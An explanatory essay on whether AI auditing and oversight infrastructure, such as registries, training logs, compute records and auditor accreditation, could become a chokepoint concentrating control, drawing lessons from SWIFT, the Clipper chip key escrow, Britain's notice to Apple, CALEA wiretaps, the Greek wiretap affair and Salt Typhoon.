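# Could the systems for auditing AI models become a chokepoint that concentrates control over AI?

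## How a system for checking AI can become a means of controlling it

Oversight infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the standing technical and legal systems that outsiders use to check what AI developers do. It includes official lists of models, records that developers make during training, accounts of who uses how much computing power, and bodies that test models before release. Safety rules depend on these systems because nobody can enforce a rule without a way to check whether developers follow it. But whoever runs them may gain power well beyond checking. An office that receives a report on every large model will know more about the industry than any single company does. If every model needs an office's approval, that office can also block any model.

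A chokepoint here is a point that activity must pass through, that has no substitute, and that someone can close. Lawmakers and engineers can build oversight infrastructure with or without one. Earlier systems for bank messaging, telephone wiretaps and encryption provide evidence of how chokepoints arise, sometimes without anyone planning them.

### What outsiders check, and why

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train a model instead of writing out its rules. Training software runs the model on huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. A model often has many billions of weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and a developer who publishes the weights cannot recall the copies. Training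 a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which engineers usually count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached, though the legal definition varies from law to law.

An AI audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of matters such as how a developer trained a model, what the model can do (whether it can help someone break into a computer network, for example), and whether the safeguards against misuse work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities within an audit: verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a stated figure for training compute, and evaluation, which measures what a system or a company is actually like. For both, it calls for independent auditors to see model internals, training processes, the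 allocation of compute and governance records, and to interview staff. Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so a serious audit gives an outsider access to valuable secrets.

The case for accepting that drawback is that companies' own statements are weak evidence. Published test results often leave out the exact test conditions, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. A developer may use its riskiest systems only internally. Safety staff can also face pressure to approve a model in time for its launch. Brundage and colleagues cite some direct evidence that outside checking helps. Government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them. Customers, investors and insurers have their own reasons to want this information, as do rival governments, which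 may fear what each other is building.

Outsiders can check only some of what they would like to know about AI today. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, judges that current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to prove much to another party. It considers other things verifiable now or soon, including the amount and location of compute, the origin of training data, and whether a developer followed a declared safety procedure. Compute is the favoured target because frontier training needs a lot of it, large data centres are hard to hide, engineers can measure it, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board adds that compute is "excludable", meaning that someone can keep others from using it. This helps with enforcement, but it also means that someone could halt AI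 development from the same point where it is best observed.

Four kinds of infrastructure come up throughout the debate, including registries and training logs. A registry is an official list of models, developers or chips, with facts that someone must report about each. An authority can use it to see who is building what, and a later law can make registration a condition of doing business. A training log is a record that a developer makes while training a model, such as saved copies of the weights, digital fingerprints of the data, and the settings. An auditor can compare the log with the developer's claims, but a thief could also learn a good deal from it.

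Compute records show who holds AI chips, where the chips are, or how much work they have done. They can come from chip sellers, cloud companies that rent out computing, or measuring devices in the data centre. In pre-release testing, outside examiners look for dangerous abilities in a model and try to defeat its safeguards before customers can use it. Their findings may only advise the developer, or the model's release may depend on them.

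### The power to see and the power to cut off

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out a political science theory of how a shared service turns into an instrument of control. It starts from the observation that a few hubs tend to end up handling most of the traffic in a large network. This happens because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, and because a service becomes more useful to each user as more people join. Leaving a hub is then hard, since a user who leaves alone loses contact with everyone who stays.

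Whoever has authority over a hub can gain two powers. One is the power to watch others, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer can see everyone else. The other is the power to deny others the use of the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year. In 1992 an intergovernmental body against money laundering asked for access to the records, and SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. It maintained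 that position until the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US Treasury then issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found especially hard to resist because it kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia. For years afterwards, the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorist finance.

The power to cut banks off came later, in 2012, when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, including the central bank, under pressure from the US Senate and a new European Union regulation. Farrell and Newman stress that both jurisdictions took part and doubt that either could easily have acted alone. But in 2018 the United States wanted Iranian banks off the network again, and SWIFT delisted key institutions under the threat of American sanctions, even though the European Union objected. Shared authority over a hub evidently gives less protection when one party can punish the operator by itself.

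A state can have one of these powers without the other. The United States could oblige the big American internet companies to hand over data, but it had few legal means of ordering them to shut other countries out, and it had publicly committed itself to an open internet. Farrell and Newman conclude that a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use the hub as it wants. *Constructing a global panopticon* (Heath, 2025) re-examines the SWIFT case and argues that legal decisions at critical points made the network usable for surveillance in the first place.

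*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, applies these ideas to the materials and hardware that AI models depend on, where a government exercises power by granting or refusing export licences. The problem is more pressing for oversight infrastructure than it was for SWIFT, because a legislature can make a registry or a testing office unavoidable on the day a statute takes effect. SWIFT took decades to become unavoidable, and did so because banks found it useful.

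### Four questions to ask of any checkpoint

The SWIFT history suggests four questions for any piece of oversight infrastructure:

1. Must the activity pass through this point?
2. Is there a substitute?
3. Who can close it, on what grounds, and with what appeal?
4. Does it hold secrets that give further power?

Commercial pressure can make audits nearly as compulsory as a legal duty would. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers will offer better terms for audited models and that government buyers will favour such models. If this happens on a large scale, a small developer may be unable to sell an unaudited model even though no law forbids it.

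The availability of substitutes depends partly on time. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that chokepoint power depends on the cost of switching and on how long it takes to qualify a new supplier or build new capacity, and that using this power encourages others to develop alternatives. SWIFT partly fits this pattern, since European politicians began to discuss their own payment channel after the 2018 dispute. Scholars disagree about how far the process goes. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as new hubs appeared, whereas Farrell and Newman argue that hubs reinforce themselves over the short to medium term. The short term matters most to a developer planning to launch next month.

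Even when developers can choose among auditors, the office that accredits those auditors can be a chokepoint. Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private auditors, with government setting baseline standards and accrediting or supervising the firms. A developer who distrusted one auditor could then go to another. But the accrediting office would have no competitor, and it could close every auditor in the market by withdrawing their accreditations.

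The third question is about the veto, the power of one party acting alone to stop a model from being trained, released or used. A veto gives its holder much less power if a court can review it within days, on grounds set out in a statute, than if an official can use it without giving reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government letter that temporarily suspended two of the company's models in June 2026 contained no specific details of the security concern.

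An office with no power to stop anyone may still hold secrets that others would pay or spy for. SWIFT's records were valuable to the US Treasury long before any bank was disconnected. Key escrow, in which a third party stores copies of encryption keys so that authorities can decrypt messages, is an extreme case of holding such secrets. In AI oversight, a registry of company names and model sizes reveals little, but an archive of training logs that includes saved weights contains the models themselves.

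### Notice, evidence and permission

How much power an authority gains also depends on what the law requires of the developer. Under a duty of notice, the developer must tell the authority what it is doing or is about to do. A duty of evidence goes further and requires the developer to prove a claim to the authority, such as that a training run stayed below a compute limit. Under a permission requirement, the developer must wait until the authority agrees. The three differ in what happens if the authority never replies. A developer that only has to give notice can carry on, and one that has to provide evidence can carry on if the proof is sound and someone else can confirm it, but one that needs permission cannot proceed.

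A requirement to report information can easily become a requirement to prove it. In an invented example, a new law requires Larkfield, a developer with forty employees, to tell a ministry how much compute it plans to use before it trains a large model. Larkfield submits the form on Monday and starts training on Tuesday. A year later, the ministry discovers that several developers have understated their figures, so it asks for cloud invoices and a training log and treats any form without them as incomplete.

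The ministry's officials cannot interpret training logs, so they rely on certificates from a single accredited laboratory. To deter cheating, they also tell cloud companies not to rent large clusters of chips to anyone who lacks a certificate for their previous model. The laboratory has a four-month queue, so Larkfield has to wait even though no statute gives anyone the right to refuse it. If the laboratory depends on the ministry for funding, an official could privately ask it to make the queue longer. Each step had a sensible reason, and no legislature voted for a licensing system.

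The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a proposal close to this sequence. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud providers would verify the notification before granting access to large-scale compute. The board notes that this could enable a licensing system, with compute reserved for certified developers from participating countries. It would initially apply only to large training runs. Even so, the cloud provider's check would make notification a condition of getting compute for those runs.

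American chemicals law changed in a similar way, though openly and by amendment. Under the US Code (2011), a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the federal environmental regulator, the EPA, at least 90 days beforehand. The wait made this more than a bare notice requirement, but the company could satisfy it whether or not the EPA had replied. Congress changed the law in 2016, and under the rules that followed, the EPA must make a determination on every notice before manufacture may begin (EPA, 2024). The document is still called a "notice", but the EPA tells submitters in its guidance to wait for the decision.

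There are good arguments for making some developers wait for approval before they release a model. Nobody can recall published weights, so an authority that is only entitled to notice might learn of a dangerous model and be unable to do anything about it. But a legislature that wants to keep a duty to notify from becoming a requirement for approval can write that into the law. The European Union's telecoms directive, *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), allows member states to require a notification from operators under a general authorisation but forbids them to require an "explicit decision" as well. An operator may start its activity as soon as it has notified, subject to separate rules on rights of use.

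## Key escrow: storing copies of everyone's encryption keys

An escrow agent has power because it stores the means of reading other people's messages, though it usually has no say over who may send them. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can unscramble it. In the simplest arrangement, the sender and receiver share one key for the length of a conversation. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper can do little except guess the key, and each extra binary digit (bit) doubles the number of possible keys. An 80-bit key has 2^80 possible values, about a million billion billion. This protection works just as well against a police officer with a warrant, and governments have been looking for a way round it for more than thirty years.

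### How the Clipper chip worked

On 16 April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, a device that would give the public strong encryption and still leave wiretaps usable. The National Security Agency, which handles American signals intelligence, had developed the chip, which went into a unit that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes the system in detail. Dorothy Denning had reviewed it for the government as an outside expert and Miles Smid managed the programme, so their paper describes the system as its builders intended it to run.

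Staff programmed the chips in batches inside a guarded facility, with officers from both escrow agents in the room. Each chip received a serial number, a unique key, and a "family key" shared by all the chips. The chip used its unique key only to encrypt the separate key that encrypted the conversation.

The workstation that generated each unique key also produced two components, one for each escrow agent. It took a random number as long as the key and compared the two digit by digit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. The random number was one component and the result of the comparison was the other. For example, if the key is 1011 and the random number is 0110, the second component is 1101. Comparing the two components in the same way gives back the key, but anyone who has only one component still faces every possible key. If the workstation had simply cut the 80-bit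 key in half, each agent would have had only 40 bits left to guess. The officers took the encrypted components away on floppy disks and locked them in safes that needed two people to open.

When two people made a secure call, their devices agreed on a session key used only for that call. Each chip then sent a 128-bit block, called the law enforcement access field, along with the call. The field contained the session key, encrypted with the chip's unique key. It also contained the chip's serial number and a short check value that let the receiving chip confirm the field was genuine. Before sending the field, the chip encrypted all of it with the family key.

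If investigators with a court order to tap a line suspected that a call was encrypted, they would pass it through a special computer, the decrypt processor, which used the family key to open the outer layer of the access field. This gave them the chip's serial number but not the session key. They then sent the serial number to both escrow agents and certified that they had legal authority for the wiretap, which a government attorney had to confirm. Officers from each agent carried their component of the chip's unique key to the monitoring site. The processor combined the two components, used the resulting key to unlock the session key, and decrypted the call. One chip's key was enough to hear both speakers, because both devices used the same session key. When the authorisation expired, the investigators had to erase the unique key and report that they had done so.

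In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users might be able to defeat the escrow check, though Denning and Smid considered this impractical for live telephone calls.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes computing standards for federal agencies, adopted the design in February 1994. NIST received 298 comments from industry organisations and individuals, nearly all hostile, according to its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The campaign group Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected 225 of them. Many commenters wanted a guarantee that escrow was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST replied that use was voluntary, even for federal agencies, and that the administration had promised not to propose new limits on encryption. NIST expected the escrow system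 to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

### Two agents, one government

Attorney General Janet Reno picked NIST itself, which is part of the Department of Commerce, and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury as the two escrow agents, according to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994). Splitting the keys between them protected against theft and against a dishonest employee, because the contents of one agent's safes would have revealed nothing about any key.

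Splitting each key between two agents gave much less protection against the government as a whole. Both agents belonged to Cabinet departments, whose heads the president can dismiss. The Attorney General chose the agents and set the rules for releasing keys, and the Department of Justice both sponsored the system and would audit it. The agents also did not judge for themselves whether a wiretap was justified. Under the procedures that Denning and Smid describe, an agent that received a proper certification had to release its component, so the second agent made the stored keys more secure but did not add an independent review of the request. In an ordinary criminal case, the judge who approved the wiretap made the independent decision, and investigators would have needed that approval even without escrow. Splitting a secret divides power only if each holder can refuse independently. Threshold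 approval, a rule that an action needs the consent of several independent parties, is meant to ensure this.

Officials were evidently aware of the criticism. In answers to a Senate subcommittee that June, NIST (1994) wrote that a government working group was looking for alternative escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments. NIST also disclosed that the Department of Justice and the FBI, which is part of that department, each held one of the two parts of the family key. This overlap mattered less because the family key revealed only serial numbers.

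*KEY ESCROW PROCEDURES* (1993), a post to an internet mailing list, quotes a draft under which people whose calls the government intercepted would gain no "substantive rights" from the rules. NIST acknowledged that two-party control had not been among the chip's design criteria and depended on administrative rules rather than on the hardware. The complete key existed in one machine while staff programmed the chip, and again in the decrypt processor during a wiretap.

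One industry commenter pointed out that anyone who obtained a chip's unique key could decrypt everything the device had ever encrypted or ever would. NIST answered that future designs could include technical limits. It told the Senate that nobody could change the key in an existing chip, because a user who could change it could also escape the escrow. An owner worried about a released key would have to buy new hardware.

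### The governments' case

Clipper was a response to a real problem. Denning and Smid argue that court-authorised interception had been essential in solving many serious crimes, including organised crime, drug trafficking, fraud, public corruption and terrorism, and that strong encryption would prevent investigators from listening to suspects' calls even with a warrant. The Department of Justice stressed that the rules on who could authorise a wiretap would stay the same, so the government was not asking for a new legal power to listen.

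Later officials made much the same case. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) quotes James Comey, then director of the FBI, who wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules. He argued that it was safer for companies to build in access while designing a product than to patch it in after the police had asked. David Cameron, then the British prime minister, said the country should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a warrant signed personally by the home secretary.

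It is harder to establish how much surveillance ability the police stood to lose. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps might be intelligible, and perhaps none. Abelson and colleagues point out that this did not happen, and they consider surveillance far more effective now than it was then. This is evidence against the forecast, but it does not show that encryption never prevents police from solving an important case.

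Governments also changed their proposals in response to criticism. According to *Key Escrow*, a history by the privacy group EPIC, the Clinton administration thought that people mainly disliked having government agencies hold the keys. From 1994 it proposed that software companies deposit spare keys with "trusted third parties" instead. In return, it offered to ease US restrictions on exporting strong encryption. In 1995, NIST announced before a workshop on the subject that the government planned to relax export controls on escrowed software with keys of up to 64 bits. Under a Bureau of Export Administration rule (1996), an application to export an escrow product would get favourable treatment if the exporter had named a key holder "satisfactory to the Department of Commerce".

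This addressed the complaint about who stored the keys, but the government still decided who was fit to store them. The approving office would have had authority over all the key holders, much like an office that accredits every AI auditor. Escrow also became less voluntary in practice. Companies could still sell unescrowed encryption at home, but a company that wanted to sell one product everywhere had a strong commercial reason to add escrow.

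The US government gave up the effort in 2000. Abelson and colleagues attribute this partly to pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and to political resistance from the European Union. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) remained an official standard until October 2015. The chipmaker Nvidia, for instance, still cites Clipper as a cautionary example when it argues against building remote controls into its AI chips.

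### What the security experts objected to

In 1997 a group of computer scientists and security experts studied key recovery, the general name for systems that let a third party retrieve a key. *Keys Under Doormats*, which many of the same people wrote eighteen years later, summarises their findings. The root problem was that police wanted fast and reliable access, so somebody had to keep extremely sensitive keys ready for use at all times. An insider could abuse or leak those keys, and an honest but careless agency could lose them to an attacker.

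The 1997 group also found major flaws in every publicly proposed escrow design. Ordinary encryption was already hard to build correctly, and escrow made it harder. A universal system would have involved an immense number of key holders, products and users, and institutions would have had to agree on how to identify a target, check a request and pass the information on safely. The government would have needed a larger bureaucracy to test and approve products. Abelson and colleagues believe these findings helped persuade policymakers not to make escrow compulsory.

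By 2015 the argument was about messaging apps and smartphones, and "Keys Under Doormats" concluded that compulsory access would do more damage than it would have done in the 1990s. One reason was that it would undo a protection called forward secrecy. A server often has a long-term key. If that key protects the key to every conversation, a spy can record encrypted traffic for years, steal the long-term key once, and read everything. With forward secrecy, the two ends make a temporary key for each session and delete it right after use. Someone who later breaks into the server cannot read the old recordings, because the keys to them no longer exist. An access rule would require someone to keep those keys, or another way to recover the messages. Clipper had the same weakness, since one unique key opened all of a device's past and future calls.

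Systems had also become more complex. Each new feature in a program can interact with the others to create a security hole, and a rule requiring police access across the whole internet would apply to hundreds of thousands of developers around the world. Police would normally use the access feature in secret, which makes it harder to test.

Stores of keys would also attract attackers, because whoever broke in could read as much as the police could. Abelson and colleagues cite the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which many federal agencies lost sensitive data because they had all relied on one insecure institution. Engineers normally protect such valuable keys by keeping them offline or dividing them among several holders, but they argue that police demand access too quickly for either method. Clipper's plans also favored speed. In the first version, officers carried disks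 by hand, but the designers intended to replace this with electronic transmission so that investigators could decrypt a call within two hours of presenting a valid certification.

*Keys Under Doormats* argues that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle. If the United States can require access, so can Britain and China. The paper asks whether a British developer whose app has users in China would have to give access to the Chinese police, and who would decide which countries respect the rule of law enough to take part. Engineers cannot answer these questions through design. A company that operates in fifty countries could face demands from all of them, and once a key exists for one government, the others can ask for it too.

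Abelson and colleagues had no detailed government proposal to test, as they themselves complain, so they had to reconstruct the requirements from speeches and public statements. Their report is therefore good evidence about the general risks of compulsory access at internet scale, but it cannot prove that every narrower scheme would fail. Still, it seems fair for them to expect governments that want such a rule to first publish technical requirements that others can examine.

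### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that the notice requires the operator to maintain the ability to help when it receives a warrant, but does not itself authorise surveillance. That ability can include removing encryption the operator has applied. The operator can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but it may not disclose the notice without the home secretary's permission.

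In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice covering users worldwide. The dispute concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Under the standard setting, Apple keeps the keys to backups and photos in its data centres and can decrypt those files in response to a lawful request. In effect, Apple is the escrow agent for its customers. With Advanced Data Protection on, the keys to most of the data stay on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data.

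Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain that same month rather than redesigning it. This appears to have amounted to compliance, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). Apple cannot switch the feature off remotely for people who already have it. These users will have a period in which to disable it themselves if they want to keep using their accounts, according to an Apple support page quoted in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026). Apple had not set a deadline as of November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (anoni.net community, 2026).

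Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" about Britain's demand and ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared it to something one would hear about in China. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But within weeks the Home Office issued a new order, according to the *Financial Times*. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new order covers only users in the UK. So the question of which governments get access arose first between two close allies, and they seem to have settled it by exempting Americans but not British users.

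The litigation has so far been mostly about secrecy. Apple went to the tribunal in early 2025. The Home Office argued that even the existence of the case had to stay secret, but the tribunal rejected this in April 2025. It later dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have their own claim. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, Britain's information regulator, accepted the Home Office's refusal to tell a member of the public whether it held any information about a notice.

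On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple has received a notice. Keenan and Basri believe that no court had ever before confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) stresses that the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and the notice's contents remain secret. The judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) also records a letter from two members of the US Congress, who wrote that Apple had needed British permission to discuss the matter with its own government. Britain had reportedly let the company brief the vice president and the attorney general but not discuss the details with Congress.

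Apple disputes that the Act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. The government replies that a judge can already authorise a search of a suspect's home, parcels or car, and that elected governments and independent judges, rather than companies, should decide matters of public safety. The argument about who should decide has some force, because without a legal rule Apple alone decides what the police can read. The comparison with a house search is weaker, because a warrant to search one house does not require every other householder to deposit a key.

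### The four questions applied to escrow

Clipper was voluntary, and anyone in the United States could lawfully choose other encryption, which probably contributed to its failure. A British notice binds the company that receives it and, through the company, its customers. They can move to another service, but switching is less useful because the secrecy rule prevents them from finding out whether that service has received a notice too.

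Escrow agents could not stop a call, so nobody held a formal veto, but the US government could still block products. The Department of Commerce could withhold favourable export treatment from a product if it disliked the key holder, and the government approved the companies that made the chips. In Britain, new users can no longer get Apple's Advanced Data Protection, although no minister announced a ban. An order to maintain access works as a veto on any product whose whole purpose is to keep out everyone but the user. Apple can appeal, but almost two years after it first went to the tribunal, no judge has ruled on whether the government may demand this access.

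Escrow does worst on the question about secrets. Clipper's two databases together would have held the unique key of every chip in use. A thief who copied both databases, the codes that protected them and the family key could have decrypted any recorded call from any of the chips. Owners could not have changed their chips' keys afterwards.

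## Wiretap systems built into telephone networks, and who misused them

In October 1994, eight months after the US government adopted the Clipper design, Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994). Clipper was voluntary and relied on stored keys, whereas CALEA requires every telephone company to build its network so that it can copy a customer's calls to the police when it receives a lawful order. The FBI had told Congress that digital exchanges were making wiretaps harder (Congressional Research Service, 2009, *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*). Police, industry and privacy groups agreed that Congress meant to preserve existing surveillance powers, not add new ones. Unlike key escrow, the CALEA system went into general use, so there is a record of what happened to it.

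### What carriers must build

Under a court order or other lawful authority, a carrier must be able to isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen. It must be able to do the same with "call-identifying information", such as the numbers dialled and the origin and destination of each call. It must deliver both in a format that the police can transmit to their own building. The target should not notice the wiretap, and the carrier must keep it secret and protect other customers' calls.

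An investigator typically brings the carrier an order for a particular telephone number, and a carrier employee then has to switch the interception on. CALEA does not allow the police to activate a wiretap inside the carrier's switching premises by themselves. The police receive a live copy of the target's calls and the call-identifying information, or only the call-identifying information if that is all the order covers. An order for the content of calls requires stronger evidence, including probable cause to believe that someone is committing one of a list of specific crimes.

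The carrier must also keep a signed record of every interception, including those made without proper authority, under a federal rule reproduced by FindLaw. The record gives the telephone or circuit number, the start time, the type of interception, the officer who presented the order, the person who signed the order and the employee in charge. But the carrier decides how long to keep the records, and the rule does not require it to send them to a court or an outside auditor. Under a companion rule, *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control*, a carrier that discovers a compromised wiretap must report it to the police agencies affected.

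Every wiretap involves a carrier employee, who is outside the government, a safeguard that Clipper's two escrow agents did not provide. But the employee checks only that an order exists, not whether it is justified.

CALEA has limits. The police cannot dictate the design of a network, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. A carrier has to decrypt a customer's communications only if it supplied the encryption and holds the key. People who wanted private calls could therefore still lawfully use encryption to which their carrier had no key.

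The system's scope still grew. In 1997 an industry association adopted a technical standard for the interface, J-STD-025. The FBI objected that the standard did too little and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, to add eleven capabilities. The FCC eventually added six. It also kept a feature, opposed by privacy groups, that gives police the location of the nearest cell site at the start and end of a mobile call. Congress had excluded "information services" from the law, but in 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006.

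Compliance has also become a condition of entering the market. According to the FCC, a provider must file a security plan for its wiretap system before it starts service, and under a 2023 order an internet telephone company must certify that it complies with CALEA to obtain telephone numbers directly. Carriers may hire outside firms to run interceptions. These firms do not have to register, although a firm with many clients could have access to many networks.

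### The tapping of the Greek prime minister

The clearest case of outsiders misusing a lawful wiretap function comes from Greece. *The Athens affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reports that the victims included the prime minister, the mayor of Athens and at least 100 other prominent people, among them a US embassy employee. All were customers of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. The Register's *Greek mobile wiretap scandal unpicked* (2007) reports that the tapping lasted about nine months, from June 2004 to March 2005, and that the targets also included journalists and Arabs living in Greece. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2007), describes it as the abuse of a system meant to let the police eavesdrop. The function had come with Vodafone Greece's exchange equipment, and the company was not using it for police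 wiretaps at the time.

Vodafone found the unauthorised software in March 2005 and removed it. The public learned of it only in February 2006, when a minister announced that "persons unknown" had installed it. The European Court of Human Rights recounts these events in *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece*, a case about the death of a Vodafone engineer the day after the company ordered the removal.

No court has established who was responsible. In 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official who had worked at the US embassy in Athens. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) cites an unnamed former US intelligence official who said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had installed the equipment with the Greek government's approval, to help protect the 2004 Olympics, and had secretly turned it back on after the Games. The head of the NSA at the time declined to discuss it. If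 the account is right, the Greek government agreed to a temporary system but had no way to make sure it ended. However, the central claim rests on anonymous sources, and the only firm conclusion is that someone used the wiretapping function against Greece's own government.

### Lists of targets

A record of who is under surveillance can be worth stealing even if it contains no conversations. The Japan Times (2013) carried a *Washington Post* report that Chinese hackers who had broken into Google several years earlier had reached a database with years of information about US surveillance targets, including court orders for surveillance. Some of those orders could have concerned suspected Chinese agents with Gmail accounts. A foreign intelligence service that found its agents on such a list could warn them or feed false information to the people watching them.

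The report came from current and former US officials, who did not know how much the hackers had learned. Google's database was not a CALEA system, but it held much the same facts that a telephone carrier must record about each wiretap. Records that allow oversight of the police are also useful to the people the police are watching, and AI training records raise a similar problem.

### Salt Typhoon

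In September 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that a hacking group called Salt Typhoon, which US officials link to the Chinese state, had broken into American telecommunications companies. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) reports that the campaign hit at least eight US communications companies and affected dozens of countries. In August 2025 the FBI raised the count to at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the hackers hit hundreds of companies, including AT&T, Verizon, Viasat, Charter and Windstream. T-Mobile largely escaped because it noticed the intrusion early. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Washington state and cut the cable of a compromised system.

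In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. US officials later said the intruders could locate millions of people and record calls at will.

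That statement confirms that the hackers took material connected with lawful surveillance, but not that they got in through the wiretap interface. The FCC says they exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Carriers also keep call records for their own purposes, so hackers could have stolen those even in a country with no wiretap law.

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. The law requires carriers to ensure that interceptions happen "only" with lawful authority, and the FCC read this as a duty to keep out hackers as well as police officers without an order. It added that a carrier was unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring more than a password to log in.

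The FCC withdrew the ruling on 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, who had dissented from it. The majority pointed out that the relevant clause covers only interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", and argued that interception means capturing a communication in transit, not copying stored data. It also held that the FCC could enforce the clause only through formal rules, which require public comment. Carriers had promised to fix known flaws faster and share more information about threats, and the majority considered this cooperation more effective than a vague general duty.

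Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that CALEA's text does impose a security duty and that voluntary promises leave the government with no standard to apply after the next breach. The majority's complaint about the lack of public comment seems fair, but Gomez had proposed a new rulemaking that would have addressed it, and her colleagues declined. The FCC now reads CALEA as compelling carriers to build access for the police but giving the regulator little power to make them secure the rest of the network.

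*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government had received a warning roughly four years earlier that weaknesses in the national networks had created a "perilous" situation. The warning came in a cyber agency's report that the government withheld, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. In August, a House committee reported in *Stranger Pings* (2026) that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept extensive operations in the United States after regulators denied or revoked their licences. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This does not prove that the carrier took part.

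The network the FBI uses to manage wiretaps was also breached. The FBI noticed unusual activity on it in February and later classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). The network is unclassified but holds the results of surveillance orders and personal details of people under investigation. The FBI has not named the intruder. CPO Magazine quotes a security executive who cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that investigators suspect hackers linked to the Chinese government. Tighter security at the telephone companies would not protect information once it has reached the police.

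### Misuse by people with authorised access

Thousands of government employees can search surveillance databases as part of their jobs, without having to break in as hackers do. The best evidence about how they use this access concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Masnick and Cushing explain in *backdoor searches* that the NSA also collects the messages of Americans who talk to those foreigners, and that the FBI can then search the stored messages.

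The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which dates from 1978 (CNN, *Spy Court Fast Facts*, 2026), authorises the programme and reviews reports of violations. In May 2023 the government released a 2022 court opinion that described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for crime victims, people arrested at protests in 2020 and suspects in the attack on the US Capitol. In one batch, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and Justice Department reviewers found adequate grounds for only eight of the search terms. The government attributed most of the errors to staff misunderstanding the rules.

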